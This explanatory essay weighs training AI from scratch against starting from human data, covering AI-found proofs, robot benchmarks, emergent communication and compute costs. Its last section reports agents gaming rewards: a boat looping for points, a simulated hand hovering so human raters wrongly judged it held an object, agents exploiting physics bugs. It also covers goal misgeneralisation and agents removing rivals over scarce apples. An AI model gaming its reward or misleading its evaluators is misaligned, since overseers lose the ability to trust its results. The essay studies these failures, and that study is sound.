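Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to lead Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that plans to train AI without starting from human data. In April, it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026). *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia, which co-led the round, describes the planned system as a "superlearner" that would acquire all its knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs. It would learn in an environment built for that purpose, without pre-training or imitation.

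This plan is bolder than the one in Silver and Sutton's essay, and it broadly resembles XLand on a much larger scale. Ineffable would need a world rich enough for an agent to learn science as well as movement, and rewards that lead the agent from movement to science.

The company has money, computing power and experienced staff. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). In September it confirmed hiring six cofounders, four from DeepMind. Wojciech Czarnecki, who will oversee its science team, worked on both AlphaStar and XLand. Junhyuk Oh, who led the RL work on AlphaStar, will run RL at Ineffable. Kahn reports no experimental results from the company, which declined to comment beyond confirming the hires. The investment shows that wealthy backers take the idea seriously, but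 it isn't evidence that a superlearner will work.

Oh's earlier research is more relevant evidence. People normally write the rule by which an RL agent learns, such as the loss functions in Dreamer. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, with Silver as a co-author, had a machine find the rule instead. They describe the method in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), published in *Nature*. It has two loops:

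1. In the inner loop, many agents play different games. A separate network, the meta-network, receives a record of each agent's actions, predictions and rewards. It puts out targets, and the agent adjusts its weights θ to bring its policy and predictions closer to them.
2. In the outer loop, the system checks how much reward the agents earn after these adjustments. It then changes the meta-network's own weights η so that its targets produce better agents.

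The inner loop changes θ to reduce the distance between the agent's outputs and the targets, and the outer loop changes η to increase J(θ), the agents' expected return. Nothing in this setup specifies what the agents should predict, so the meta-network can learn to define useful quantities other than the value function.

The researchers ran this process on 57 Atari games. The resulting rule beat every existing rule on those games and several leading algorithms on games that weren't used to discover it. Adding more varied environments improved the rule further. RL can therefore improve without a person devising each improvement, and Kahn takes Oh's appointment as a sign that Ineffable will automate some of its research in this way. However, all the games came with a ready-made score. A better learning rule would help an agent learn more from its rewards, but people would still have to find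 suitable rewards for open-ended problems.

### Language models and new mathematics

Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that training centred on human data had imposed a ceiling, so that "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". Mathematics is a good place to test this, because a proof that nobody has written can't be in the training data, and a computer can check whether it is correct.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann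 Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof the next day.

The proof is new, but it is harder to judge how new its ideas are. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that a solution would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Four days after the release, Williams (2026) wrote in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof was still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contained ideas useful elsewhere. Mathematicians were also studying a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. If that draft is correct, a human was also able to prove the hypothesis.

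More is known about the methods behind another result. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

They look almost the same, but for an n-by-n grid a computer can find the determinant in about n³ steps, while the best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ. The conjecture was that no method using only addition and multiplication could compute the permanent in a polynomial number of steps, such as n³ or n¹⁰. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must be at least

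exp(c · (log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c. A polynomial nᵏ equals exp(k · log n). Dividing the first exponent by the second gives (c/k) · (log n)^(1/3), which grows without limit as n increases, so the permanent eventually needs more steps than any polynomial allows. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) gives his first impression of how the proofs work. Both seem to use a difficult new step that compresses a calculation, followed by diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Neither uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that experts had developed to attack a closely related question, so the models didn't simply complete the experts' plan. They combined an old technique with something new, as human mathematicians usually do.

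Some AI results have stayed closer to existing work. In August, Anthropic presented a result about the Riemann zeta function, which Claude had reached after failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as an extension of mathematicians' ideas. Other results have looked very strange to specialists. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years working towards a proof. Such proofs rely on codes that store information with enough repetition for a few spot checks to reveal errors. Moshkovitz recognised none of the usual codes and called the proof "some alien craziness". She also found the paper horribly written and still suspected that a more natural proof exists.

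People have also credited AI with the central ideas in work they understand well. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a whole network, solving a problem that had been open for decades. In a passage Aaronson quotes, they say that AI generated the main ideas and that they checked and simplified them. It is no longer plausible that a model first trained on human text can only repeat what people already know.

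### Did the text or the RL do the work?

One reading of these results is that human text was never a ceiling. Human text contains definitions, methods and failed attempts from every branch of mathematics, and a model that has learned them all can find combinations that people missed. On this view, text is a good foundation for discovery, and an agent that starts from scratch gives up a great deal for no clear benefit.

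The other reading is that the RL applied after training on text produced the 2026 results. A proof checker provides the kind of grounded reward that Silver and Sutton recommend, because it accepts a valid proof whether or not any expert would have thought of it. On this view, the results belong to the era of experience and confirm Silver and Sutton's predictions about it.

Both readings could be right, since RL needs some successes to reinforce and text makes those successes more likely. Suppose a pretrained model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of proving a certain theorem on each attempt. Its chance of at least one success in N attempts is

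1 − (1 − 0.0001)ᴺ

which is 63% after 10,000 attempts and 99.3% after 50,000. The checker picks out the success, and RL makes similar attempts more likely. An untrained network would have the same trouble as a random *Minecraft* player digging at normal speed. If it had to find one particular proof of 100 symbols, choosing each from 50 possibilities, its chance per attempt would be about 10⁻¹⁷⁰. It would need to begin with much easier theorems and work upwards, as XLand's agents did with games.

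A finished proof can't show how much of it came from pretraining, RL, the computing power spent on the problem, or the mathematician working with the model. A better test would give the same problems, checker and computing power to a model before and after RL. If the pretrained model found most of the proofs by repeated guessing, that would favour the first reading. If it found almost none, RL must have added something important.

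Either way, the results weaken the case for removing human data altogether. RL may have carried these models past human knowledge, but they started from human data. Models that begin with text may still be limited in a subtler way, if they search mostly among ideas that resemble human ones and miss better ideas further away. Silver and Sutton suspect, for example, that there are more efficient ways to think than in human language. The odd code in the Unique Games proof suggests that models can get quite far from human habits, but it doesn't show what an agent without those habits would find.

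### Language models in control of a robot

Language models may look more capable in mathematics than they are elsewhere, because people write a lot of it down and computers can check it. Williams raises the possibility that the ability to prove great theorems doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Controlling a body is a harder test of what text can teach. People seldom describe how far to turn a wrist when picking up a plate, but an agent trained in a simulator can find out by trying.

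Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test of this kind. Language models write and run code to control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks include playing a toy piano, watering plants and loading a dishwasher. A model first gets five practice episodes at a task and may save notes and code. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room and layout, and starts each attempt with only those saved files.

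| Model | Complete successes in 100 episodes | Average score, with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

Astra succeeded every time at playing the piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model tested could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none of them finished with any laundry in the washing machine. They did best where general knowledge helps and the movements are fairly simple, and worst at handling awkward objects.

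Language models are also overtaking systems designed for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks them first and second in an index that combines several robot benchmarks, ahead of every dedicated robot-control design. On five benchmarks the company has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system could do at least 80% of the time rose from a quarter in August 2026 to 43% by November.

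These results don't compare human data with learning from scratch. Many dedicated robot systems also learn from human demonstrations, and Artificial Analysis tested only language models. Its five practice episodes are very little experience for RL, since DreamerV3 took 30 million steps to find its first diamond. An agent trained from scratch might learn to load the laundry with 30 million steps in a good simulator, but developers could give the same practice to a language model, which would have already learned about washing machines from human data.

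## Can trial and error reach language and science without human examples?

An agent trained from scratch has to come across every useful action by chance before reinforcement learning can strengthen it. Evolution had no human examples to copy and still produced people who talk and do science, so trial and error can produce both language and science in principle. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years, and the codes that artificial agents have invented are much simpler than any human language. An agent trained from scratch would need a far more efficient search, and much of that efficiency would have to come from well-designed tasks.

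### Finding the first success

Imagine a task with 20 steps and four choices at each step. Only one choice is right each time, and the agent gets a reward only if it makes all 20 choices correctly. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability

(1/4)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1.1 trillion

RL has nothing to reinforce until a policy first succeeds. If a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, a policy that copies people and makes each choice correctly 90% of the time succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so RL can start improving it almost at once.

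Another solution is to reward each correct step. Suppose that a wrong choice ends the attempt and the agent remembers all its mistakes. It makes at most three wrong guesses per step, and 1.5 on average, so it finishes the task after about 20 × 1.5 + 1 = 31 attempts. A real network needs many more repetitions to learn anything, but the pattern is the same for longer tasks:

| Steps in the task | Average attempts with random choices | With a policy that is right 90% of the time | With a reward for each correct step |
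|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 8 | 31 |
| 40 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 68 | 61 |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 38,000 | 151 |

Human data makes the first success vastly more likely, but small errors still compound as the task gets longer. With a reward for each step, a task five times as long takes only about five times as many attempts. Faster computers help much less than either. At a million attempts per second, random choices would take 13 days to solve the 20-step task and 38 billion years to solve the 40-step task.

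Most real tasks are more forgiving than this one. They can often be done in several ways, and people notice and correct their mistakes, so a model can learn to do the same by copying them. But real tasks can also be much longer.

Rewarding each step toward a goal requires someone to know the steps. The people who placed twelve rewards on DreamerV3's path to a diamond already knew how to make an iron pickaxe. Nobody can place such rewards on the path to a scientific discovery that hasn't happened yet. Automatic curricula such as XLand's partly avoid this problem by choosing tasks that the agent can sometimes solve, so people don't have to put the tasks in order. But people still have to supply a range of tasks in which the easy ones prepare the agent for the hard ones. Human data is therefore most valuable where nobody knows how to design such a range, which may include language.

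### Where would language come from?

Neither AdA nor DreamerV3 had any use for a language. Researchers in a field called emergent communication instead give agents a task that requires sharing information, along with symbols that mean nothing at first.

In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents from random weights on a five-by-five grid containing two items. The agents couldn't see each other, and each could find out the score of only one item. They earned a reward if they picked up the higher-scoring item together. At every step, each agent could send one of four symbols. Trained pairs succeeded in 98.7% of episodes.

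When the researchers paired an agent with a copy of itself, however, the success rate fell to 6.5%. The original partners used different signals, and each had learned to understand only the other's, so an agent couldn't understand its copy. Training in a group of three raised the rate with copies to 94.4%, and including copies as training partners raised it to 96.8%. In a second game, agents had to collect two items in the order in which they appeared. The agents' messages contained information about where and when they had seen an item, so they could refer to past events, as people do.

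Science also requires people to pass on general rules. Capone (2026) tested this with two networks in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*. A "speaker" sees a few examples of a transformation, such as recolouring a pattern and then rotating it. It sends eight symbols from a set of 32 to an "executor", which has to apply the transformation to a new pattern. The speaker's visual system was trained separately on the examples, but the rest of the speaker learned only from whether the executor succeeded.

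The pair got the whole pattern right in 15.8% of episodes with three-step transformations they had not seen before. A new executor learned the code from the speaker's messages and solved 11 to 12% of these transformations.

The order of training affected the success rate. Training on single operations first, then pairs, then triples produced the 15.8%. Training on all of them at once produced only 2.3%, because the speaker came to send nearly the same message every time. The executor then learned to ignore the messages, so changing them could no longer earn a reward. An extra incentive for the speaker to make its message depend on what it saw raised the rate to 15.0%. The problem never arose with a different set of transformations, and Capone could not predict which sets would cause it.

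### How far these codes are from human language

Someone who understands "red ball" and "blue box" can also understand "red box". This property, called compositionality, lets people express endless ideas with a limited vocabulary. Agents can often succeed at their tasks without it. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) found that most of the languages agents invented led to nearly perfect rewards but were neither compositional nor understandable to people. The languages became more compositional only when the researchers restricted how the agents could communicate.

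Capone's code has similar limits. The message for a two-step transformation contained the usual name of one of its steps only 4% of the time. In a test with 239 families of rules, the speaker used only about 50 different names, and its messages identified the right family 9% of the time. Longer messages and a larger set of symbols didn't help. Larger groups of agents don't reliably help either. According to *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024), larger human communities create more systematic languages, but experiments with groups of agents have had mixed results.

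In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) tried more than a thousand versions of a simple game in which one agent describes something and another picks it out. To measure how human-like each invented language was, they trained a small language model on it and tested how well the model could learn to predict human languages. The best invented languages did better than Hindi, which was an outlier, but were well behind Mandarin, French and Arabic. The resemblance is also only statistical, since the messages described nothing but short lists of numbers. The agents never saw human text, but the researchers used Danish text to choose the best versions of the game.

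Artificial agents may need language less than people do. Capone cites a study of two people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Both worked out hidden rules from examples as well as healthy people did, and explained them with gestures or drawings. People also use language to pass on what they know, but developers can copy an agent's weights or use one agent to train another, as DeepMind did with successive generations of agents in XLand.

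But a private code wouldn't let an agent read a chemistry textbook. It could learn to read after learning to act, for example if instruction manuals helped it earn rewards. Its training would then include human text, but it might use the text as information about the world without learning to behave like the people who wrote it.

### The big world hypothesis

Some RL researchers doubt that any simulator could prepare an agent for the real world. In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, which is that in many problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Such an agent can't observe everything or store the best action for every situation, so it has to rely on approximations and keep updating them.

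Faster computers may not solve this problem, because they also make the world more complicated. The thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which discusses the hypothesis, gives Javed and Sutton's example of Go. A simulator can imitate a beginner with nearly random moves, but to imitate AlphaZero it has to reproduce AlphaZero's complex policy. As more capable AI systems enter the world, an agent has more to predict. The argument also applies to language models that stop learning when their training ends.

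Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, give the hypothesis a mathematical form by making the agent part of the environment. Its computations happen inside the world, so the world is always larger, however much the agent grows. They score the agent by its "interactivity", which in their experiments is roughly

prediction error if learning stops − prediction error if learning continues

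An agent scores well if it keeps finding new things that it can learn to predict, and scores zero if it stops learning. That supports continual learning as a goal, but the measure rewards learning for its own sake. An agent with a fixed policy would score zero even though it might be good at a task such as washing dishes.

### Oak Lab's alternative

Sutton and Javed have left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Oak Lab's algorithms, unlike DreamerV3, learn from each moment of experience without storing or replaying it. The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that can learn and plan on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the founders call synthetic data "a big mistake". Silver's company, Ineffable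 Intelligence, is taking nearly the opposite approach and plans to train its agent in a specially built environment.

Sutton's proposed design is called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a learned way of behaving that achieves some smaller goal. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the summary of a talk by Sutton, describes five steps, which a child's toy can illustrate:

1. The agent picks out a feature of its experience, such as the sound of a rattle.
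2. It sets itself the task of producing that feature.
3. It learns an option that does so, such as grasping the rattle and shaking it.
4. It learns to predict what happens when it uses the option.
5. It plans with these predictions, choosing among whole options instead of single movements.

An agent that created its own intermediate goals would directly address the exploration problem, because it could replace a plan of thousands of small movements with a plan of 20 options, or multi-step skills. The difficulty is choosing goals that help the agent learn more useful skills later. It could also spend years on goals that don't, such as learning to make noises with rattles.

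OaK doesn't yet work on a large scale. In The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), Sutton says the main reason he can't show large examples is that OaK needs reliable continual learning, which "we don't have" yet. Neural networks tend to forget old skills as they learn new ones, and they can gradually lose the ability to learn at all.

Oak Lab's published work is still about basic components. The lab's first research post presents a learning rule that separates useful signals from noise better than the standard method, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that operates a real joystick while a camera films the game on a screen, so researchers can test learning in real time.

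### Does a simulator need to contain the whole world?

Supporters of simulators can reply that an agent doesn't need to meet everything in training if it learns general skills, such as exploring, remembering and testing its guesses, because it could then learn the details of the real world once it was there. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* also describes a more optimistic possibility. As neural networks grow, their representations seem to become more alike, perhaps because they are all approaching the same accurate model of reality. If so, agents trained in increasingly rich simulators might eventually cope with the real world straight away.

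AdA is the best evidence for this reply among agents trained from scratch, but it discovered hidden rules only in XLand, where the controls and physics were already familiar. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that agents trained in entirely fictional worlds got better at real search tasks. Those tasks differed much more from the training worlds, but the agents were language models, so they already had many general skills.

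The kind of simulator also matters. According to *PAN 2* (2026), a learned world must stay consistent, which Genie's worlds do only briefly, and must contain information that the agent has to discover. Hand-built simulators easily meet both requirements, but only for the things their designers included.

The reply is convincing for skills but much less so for facts. An agent can learn to change one thing at a time in a world with invented physics, but it can't find out there which drug cures a real disease. Simulators based on known physical laws can reveal unexpected consequences of those laws, but not laws missing from the program. Mathematics is an exception, because a proof checker contains all the rules needed to check a proof. An agent could therefore discover new mathematics entirely inside a computer, if it could overcome the exploration problem. Most other sciences would also require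 slow experiments in the real world.

### How much computing would it take?

Evolution offers a rough upper reference for the cost of starting from nothing. In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation all animals' nervous systems had performed since the first ones appeared. She multiplied about 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁵ operations per second to get 10⁴¹ operations. Training runs are tiny by comparison:

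| System | Operations |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3, one *Minecraft* agent | At most 2 × 10²⁰ |
| AlphaZero, Go | At most 5 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model | 3 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1, Meta's largest 2024 language model | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Evolution, by Cotra's estimate | 10⁴¹ |

OpenAI and Meta published the totals for their models. The figures for the two agents are upper limits that assume the chips ran at full speed throughout. DreamerV3 ran for nine days on one processor capable of 312 trillion operations per second. AlphaZero ran for thirteen days on 5,000 chips, each capable of 92 trillion operations per second.

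Training Llama 3.1 took at least 150,000 times as much computing as training DreamerV3, so the gap between agents trained from scratch and language models partly reflects how much computing developers have used. But training AlphaZero on one board game may have taken more computing than training GPT-3 on text about almost every subject. More computing alone is unlikely to close the gap if each new skill requires that much.

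Cotra's total is about 2.5 quadrillion times the compute used to train Llama 3.1. A designed process could need far less. Evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, and it acted only through which animals survived and reproduced, whereas RL can adjust every weight in a network after each batch of experience. Most of what an animal learned died with it, while developers can copy a trained network in minutes. They can also choose useful tasks and skip long periods in which nothing happens.

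The figure isn't a strict upper limit, though, because it covers only the animals' nervous systems. A simulator would also have to compute the world around them. Evolution may also have produced intelligence by luck. Only a planet where intelligence evolved would have anyone to make the estimate, so the fact that it evolved on Earth doesn't show that a second attempt would succeed with the same amount of computation.

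A single human upbringing takes far less computation. Cotra put it at about 10²⁴ operations, only a few times more than GPT-3's training. But a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and grows up surrounded by people who talk. An agent trained from scratch has neither advantage, so its training would probably take between 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ operations.

Better engineering can make each attempt faster. *Reinforcement Learning at the Hyperscale* (Foerster, 2024) reports that running the simulator and the training together on graphics processors has made many RL tasks orders of magnitude faster. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues needed only one consumer graphics card for their foraging agents. Such gains matter most when the tasks already lead the agent towards success. If each attempt runs a thousand times faster, a random search with four choices per step can reach only about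 five steps further in the same time, because 4⁵ = 1,024.

### What progress would look like

An agent trained from scratch would make real progress on exploration if it found a diamond in the normal version of *Minecraft*, with ordinary digging and a reward only for the diamond, because it would have to find the intermediate steps itself. Success in a simulator built by a different team, with new controls and physics, would be good evidence that the agent had learned general skills.

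The important sign that agents were developing language would be a code that kept growing. They would need to describe hundreds of rules without running out of names, combine familiar symbols to express new ideas, and teach the code to newcomers. In science, a sign could be an agent proving a theorem that mathematicians had not, without ever having seen a human proof.

Researchers would learn even more by giving a language model and an agent trained from scratch the same robot tasks, practice time and total computing budget, including the compute used for pretraining, then repeating the test with larger budgets. If the language model's lead shrank with each larger budget, training from scratch would be catching up. Researchers would learn very little from another superhuman board-game player, because AlphaZero reached that level in 2017.

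## What goals have agents trained from scratch turned out to have?

Agents trained from scratch have often learned to pursue something that merely accompanied reward in training, such as reaching the end of a level. They have also found unintended ways to collect reward. Most of the evidence comes from small agents in simple games, many of which researchers designed to bring out such mistakes. The evidence shows that an agent's goal can't be inferred from its reward function, but it is of little use for estimating how often larger agents would make the same mistakes.

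### Two ways to go wrong

Specification gaming is earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in circles to hit them. It crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but its score was on average about 20% higher than that of human players.

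Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

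An observer can tell the two apart by scoring the behaviour with the training reward, which is high for the boat and low for the runner. The observer also has to check that the agent still acts competently, because an agent that gets stuck has lost its ability rather than changed its goal.

| Problem | Competent behaviour? | Score on the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Yes | High |
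| Goal misgeneralisation | Yes | Low in the new situation |
| Loss of ability | No | Low in the new situation |

Langosco and colleagues gave "competent" a precise meaning in a small grid world. They calculated how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal and if it were following an arbitrary rule, then used these figures to calculate the probability that it was pursuing a goal. This was over 99.9% for an agent that walked steadily to the place where its target used to be, and 7% for an agent that got lost after starting from a new position. The method is impractical in large environments because nobody can list all the possible goals and rules.

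Sometimes nobody knows what reward a behaviour would have received in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) discusses InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting. The model had misgeneralised if the people who rated its answers in training would have disliked this one, but if they would have liked it, their ratings were at fault. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two problems can occur together.

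### What the CoinRun agents learned

A program generates the CoinRun levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising them and has to learn to jump over obstacles and avoid monsters. Langosco and colleagues' agents did this well. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

When only 2% of training levels had the coin in a random place, the agents became much more likely to collect it in the test. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

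It is less clear whether the original agents were trying to go right or to reach the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. But its value function gave the highest estimates just before the wall, and adding a coin did not change them significantly. The policy and the value function had therefore learned different goals, and neither was the intended goal of getting the coin.

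In another game, Keys and Chests, the agent was rewarded for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying. The agent behaved as if collecting keys, which had been useful only for opening chests, had become a goal in itself.

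Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn such substitutes when they are simpler than the real goal or provide more frequent feedback. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for reproducing, yet people care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. The analogy is suggestive, but evolution and RL change their learners in very different ways.

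### Hide-and-seek and other loopholes

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of OpenAI agents from random weights to play hide-and-seek in a simulated 3D world with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders received 1 point at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite. The agents got no reward for touching the objects, and each team's progress set a new problem for the other:

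1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to climb in.
4. Ten million games later, hiders had learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.
5. After 380 million games in all, seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto it and "surfed" it to the shelter.
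6. Hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building.

The researchers had expected the game to end at the fourth stage. Surfing worked because the simulator let an agent move itself even when it wasn't touching the ground, and any box it gripped moved with it. Other agents used boxes as a shield to escape from the play area, or exploited errors in the simulated physics.

A person can see that climbing a ramp is clever play and surfing a box exploits a bug, but nothing in the agents' training distinguished the two. The agents found both through the same trial and error, because both led to reward. An agent first trained to imitate people would at least start out favouring the moves that people usually make.

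Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, maintains a public list of examples of specification gaming. In one, a simulated robot arm was meant to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. In another, a simulated hand was rewarded based on whether people watching videos of it judged that it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it. The second case is more worrying because the agent learned behaviour that misled the people judging it. The agent needn't have represented those people at all, since reward alone could have favoured that position.

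A list of failures can't show how common failures are, because people record the surprising cases and not the many training runs in which an agent did what its designer wanted.

### An agent that followed the wrong leader

Shah and colleagues' most revealing example is an agent that DeepMind built to learn from others, not to fail. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent's environment, a 3D world with hills, obstacles and several coloured spheres. The agent has to visit the spheres in a repeating order, which it isn't told and which changes each episode. It gets 1 point for its first sphere and for each correct one after that, and loses a point for each wrong one.

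With five spheres there are 4! = 24 possible cycles, and the game rewards one of them and its reverse, so a random guess is right one time in twelve. Agents that trained alone learned to avoid the spheres. DeepMind also provided a scripted partner that visited the spheres in the correct order. The partner disappeared and reappeared during training. The agent received no reward for following the partner, but an additional training objective required it to predict the partner's position, which encouraged it to pay attention to the partner.

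The researchers measured how much the agent learned from its partner with

CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo)/E

Here E is the expert's score, and the three values of A are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, and present for only the first half. Suppose the expert scores 20 and the agent scores nothing alone. If the agent follows perfectly but forgets the route when the expert leaves, it scores 20 with the expert present throughout and 10 with the expert present for the first half, so CT is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. If it also remembers the route, it scores 20 in both cases and CT is 1.

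In a small, empty world, CT rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow the expert, then approached 1 as it learned to remember. CT then fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to find the order by experiment. It eventually outscored the expert. When DeepMind made the worlds harder as the agent improved, the agent continued to rely on the expert.

The agent followed the expert extremely faithfully. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), reports a test in which the expert demonstrated one of the two equally good directions around the cycle. In 1,000 trials, every cycle the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown.

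Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it around the course, skilfully avoiding obstacles but losing point after point. It did far worse than an agent acting at random, and would have done better by standing still. It received its latest reward as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem. The DeepMind team had also found that after an incorrect demonstration, the agent kept repeating the wrong route once its partner was gone.

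The reward function was correct throughout, but in training the partner had always been a near-perfect guide, so "follow the partner" and "visit the spheres in the right order" led to the same behaviour. DeepMind suggests training with a mix of partners, including some who are careless and some who have different goals, so that the agent learns whom to trust.

### Copying for reward

Through reward, these agents learned a general skill of watching a partner and repeating what it did, though copying was not itself rewarded. The behavior they repeated came from whichever partner was present. They learned to imitate without acquiring a human imitation prior, which would have been in their weights before they met any partner.

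People wrote the expert's program, so the agents learned from a guide that humans had designed. But they could also copy routes from recordings of a real person, which they had never encountered in training, and they copied the anti-expert just as readily. Without a partner, they had no human behaviour to rely on. In the small world, they also imitated less once experimenting earned more reward than copying.

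If an agent of this kind looked trusting or sociable while following someone, that would be weak evidence of a human-like character. An agent rewarded equally in training for copying a kind person or a cruel one would have no reason to prefer the kind one.

### What agents do when resources are scarce

Even a single agent can ruin its own supplies. Shah and colleagues gave an agent one point for each tree it cut down in a small grid with room for ten trees. The chance that a new tree would appear at each step was

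r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n)/log(11))

where n is the number of trees standing. With nine trees left, r is 0.29. With one left, it is 0.09, so a new tree appears about every 12 steps. With none left, the average wait is a million steps.

At first the agent was so clumsy that getting better at cutting trees always increased its reward. Its own improvement then made its old goal fail, because it had become good enough to clear most of its worlds completely. It got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the forest never grew back.

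Agents trained together also learn how to treat each other. In a 2017 DeepMind study of social dilemmas, Joel Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents to collect apples. Each agent could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game, but earned nothing for doing so. When apples were plentiful, the agents mostly left each other alone. When apples were scarce, they learned to fire much more often, and agents with larger networks were more aggressive. In a second game, two wolves earned more if they were close together when one of them caught the prey, and agents with larger networks cooperated more. In both games, greater ability made the agents better at earning reward, whether by fighting or by cooperating.

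In another DeepMind study that year, led by Julien Perolat, twelve agents shared an orchard where apples grew back faster near other apples. As the agents became better at harvesting, they stripped the orchard. They later learned to remove one another with the beam, which left fewer agents picking at any time and let the apples recover. On maps with areas that were easy to defend, some agents kept the others out and collected much more than they did.

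None of these agents was rewarded for another agent's success or suffering. Both their aggression and their restraint were means of getting apples. People in similar situations also fight over resources, but feelings of fairness or sympathy often restrain them. Training in these games would not have produced such feelings unless they increased the agents' own reward.

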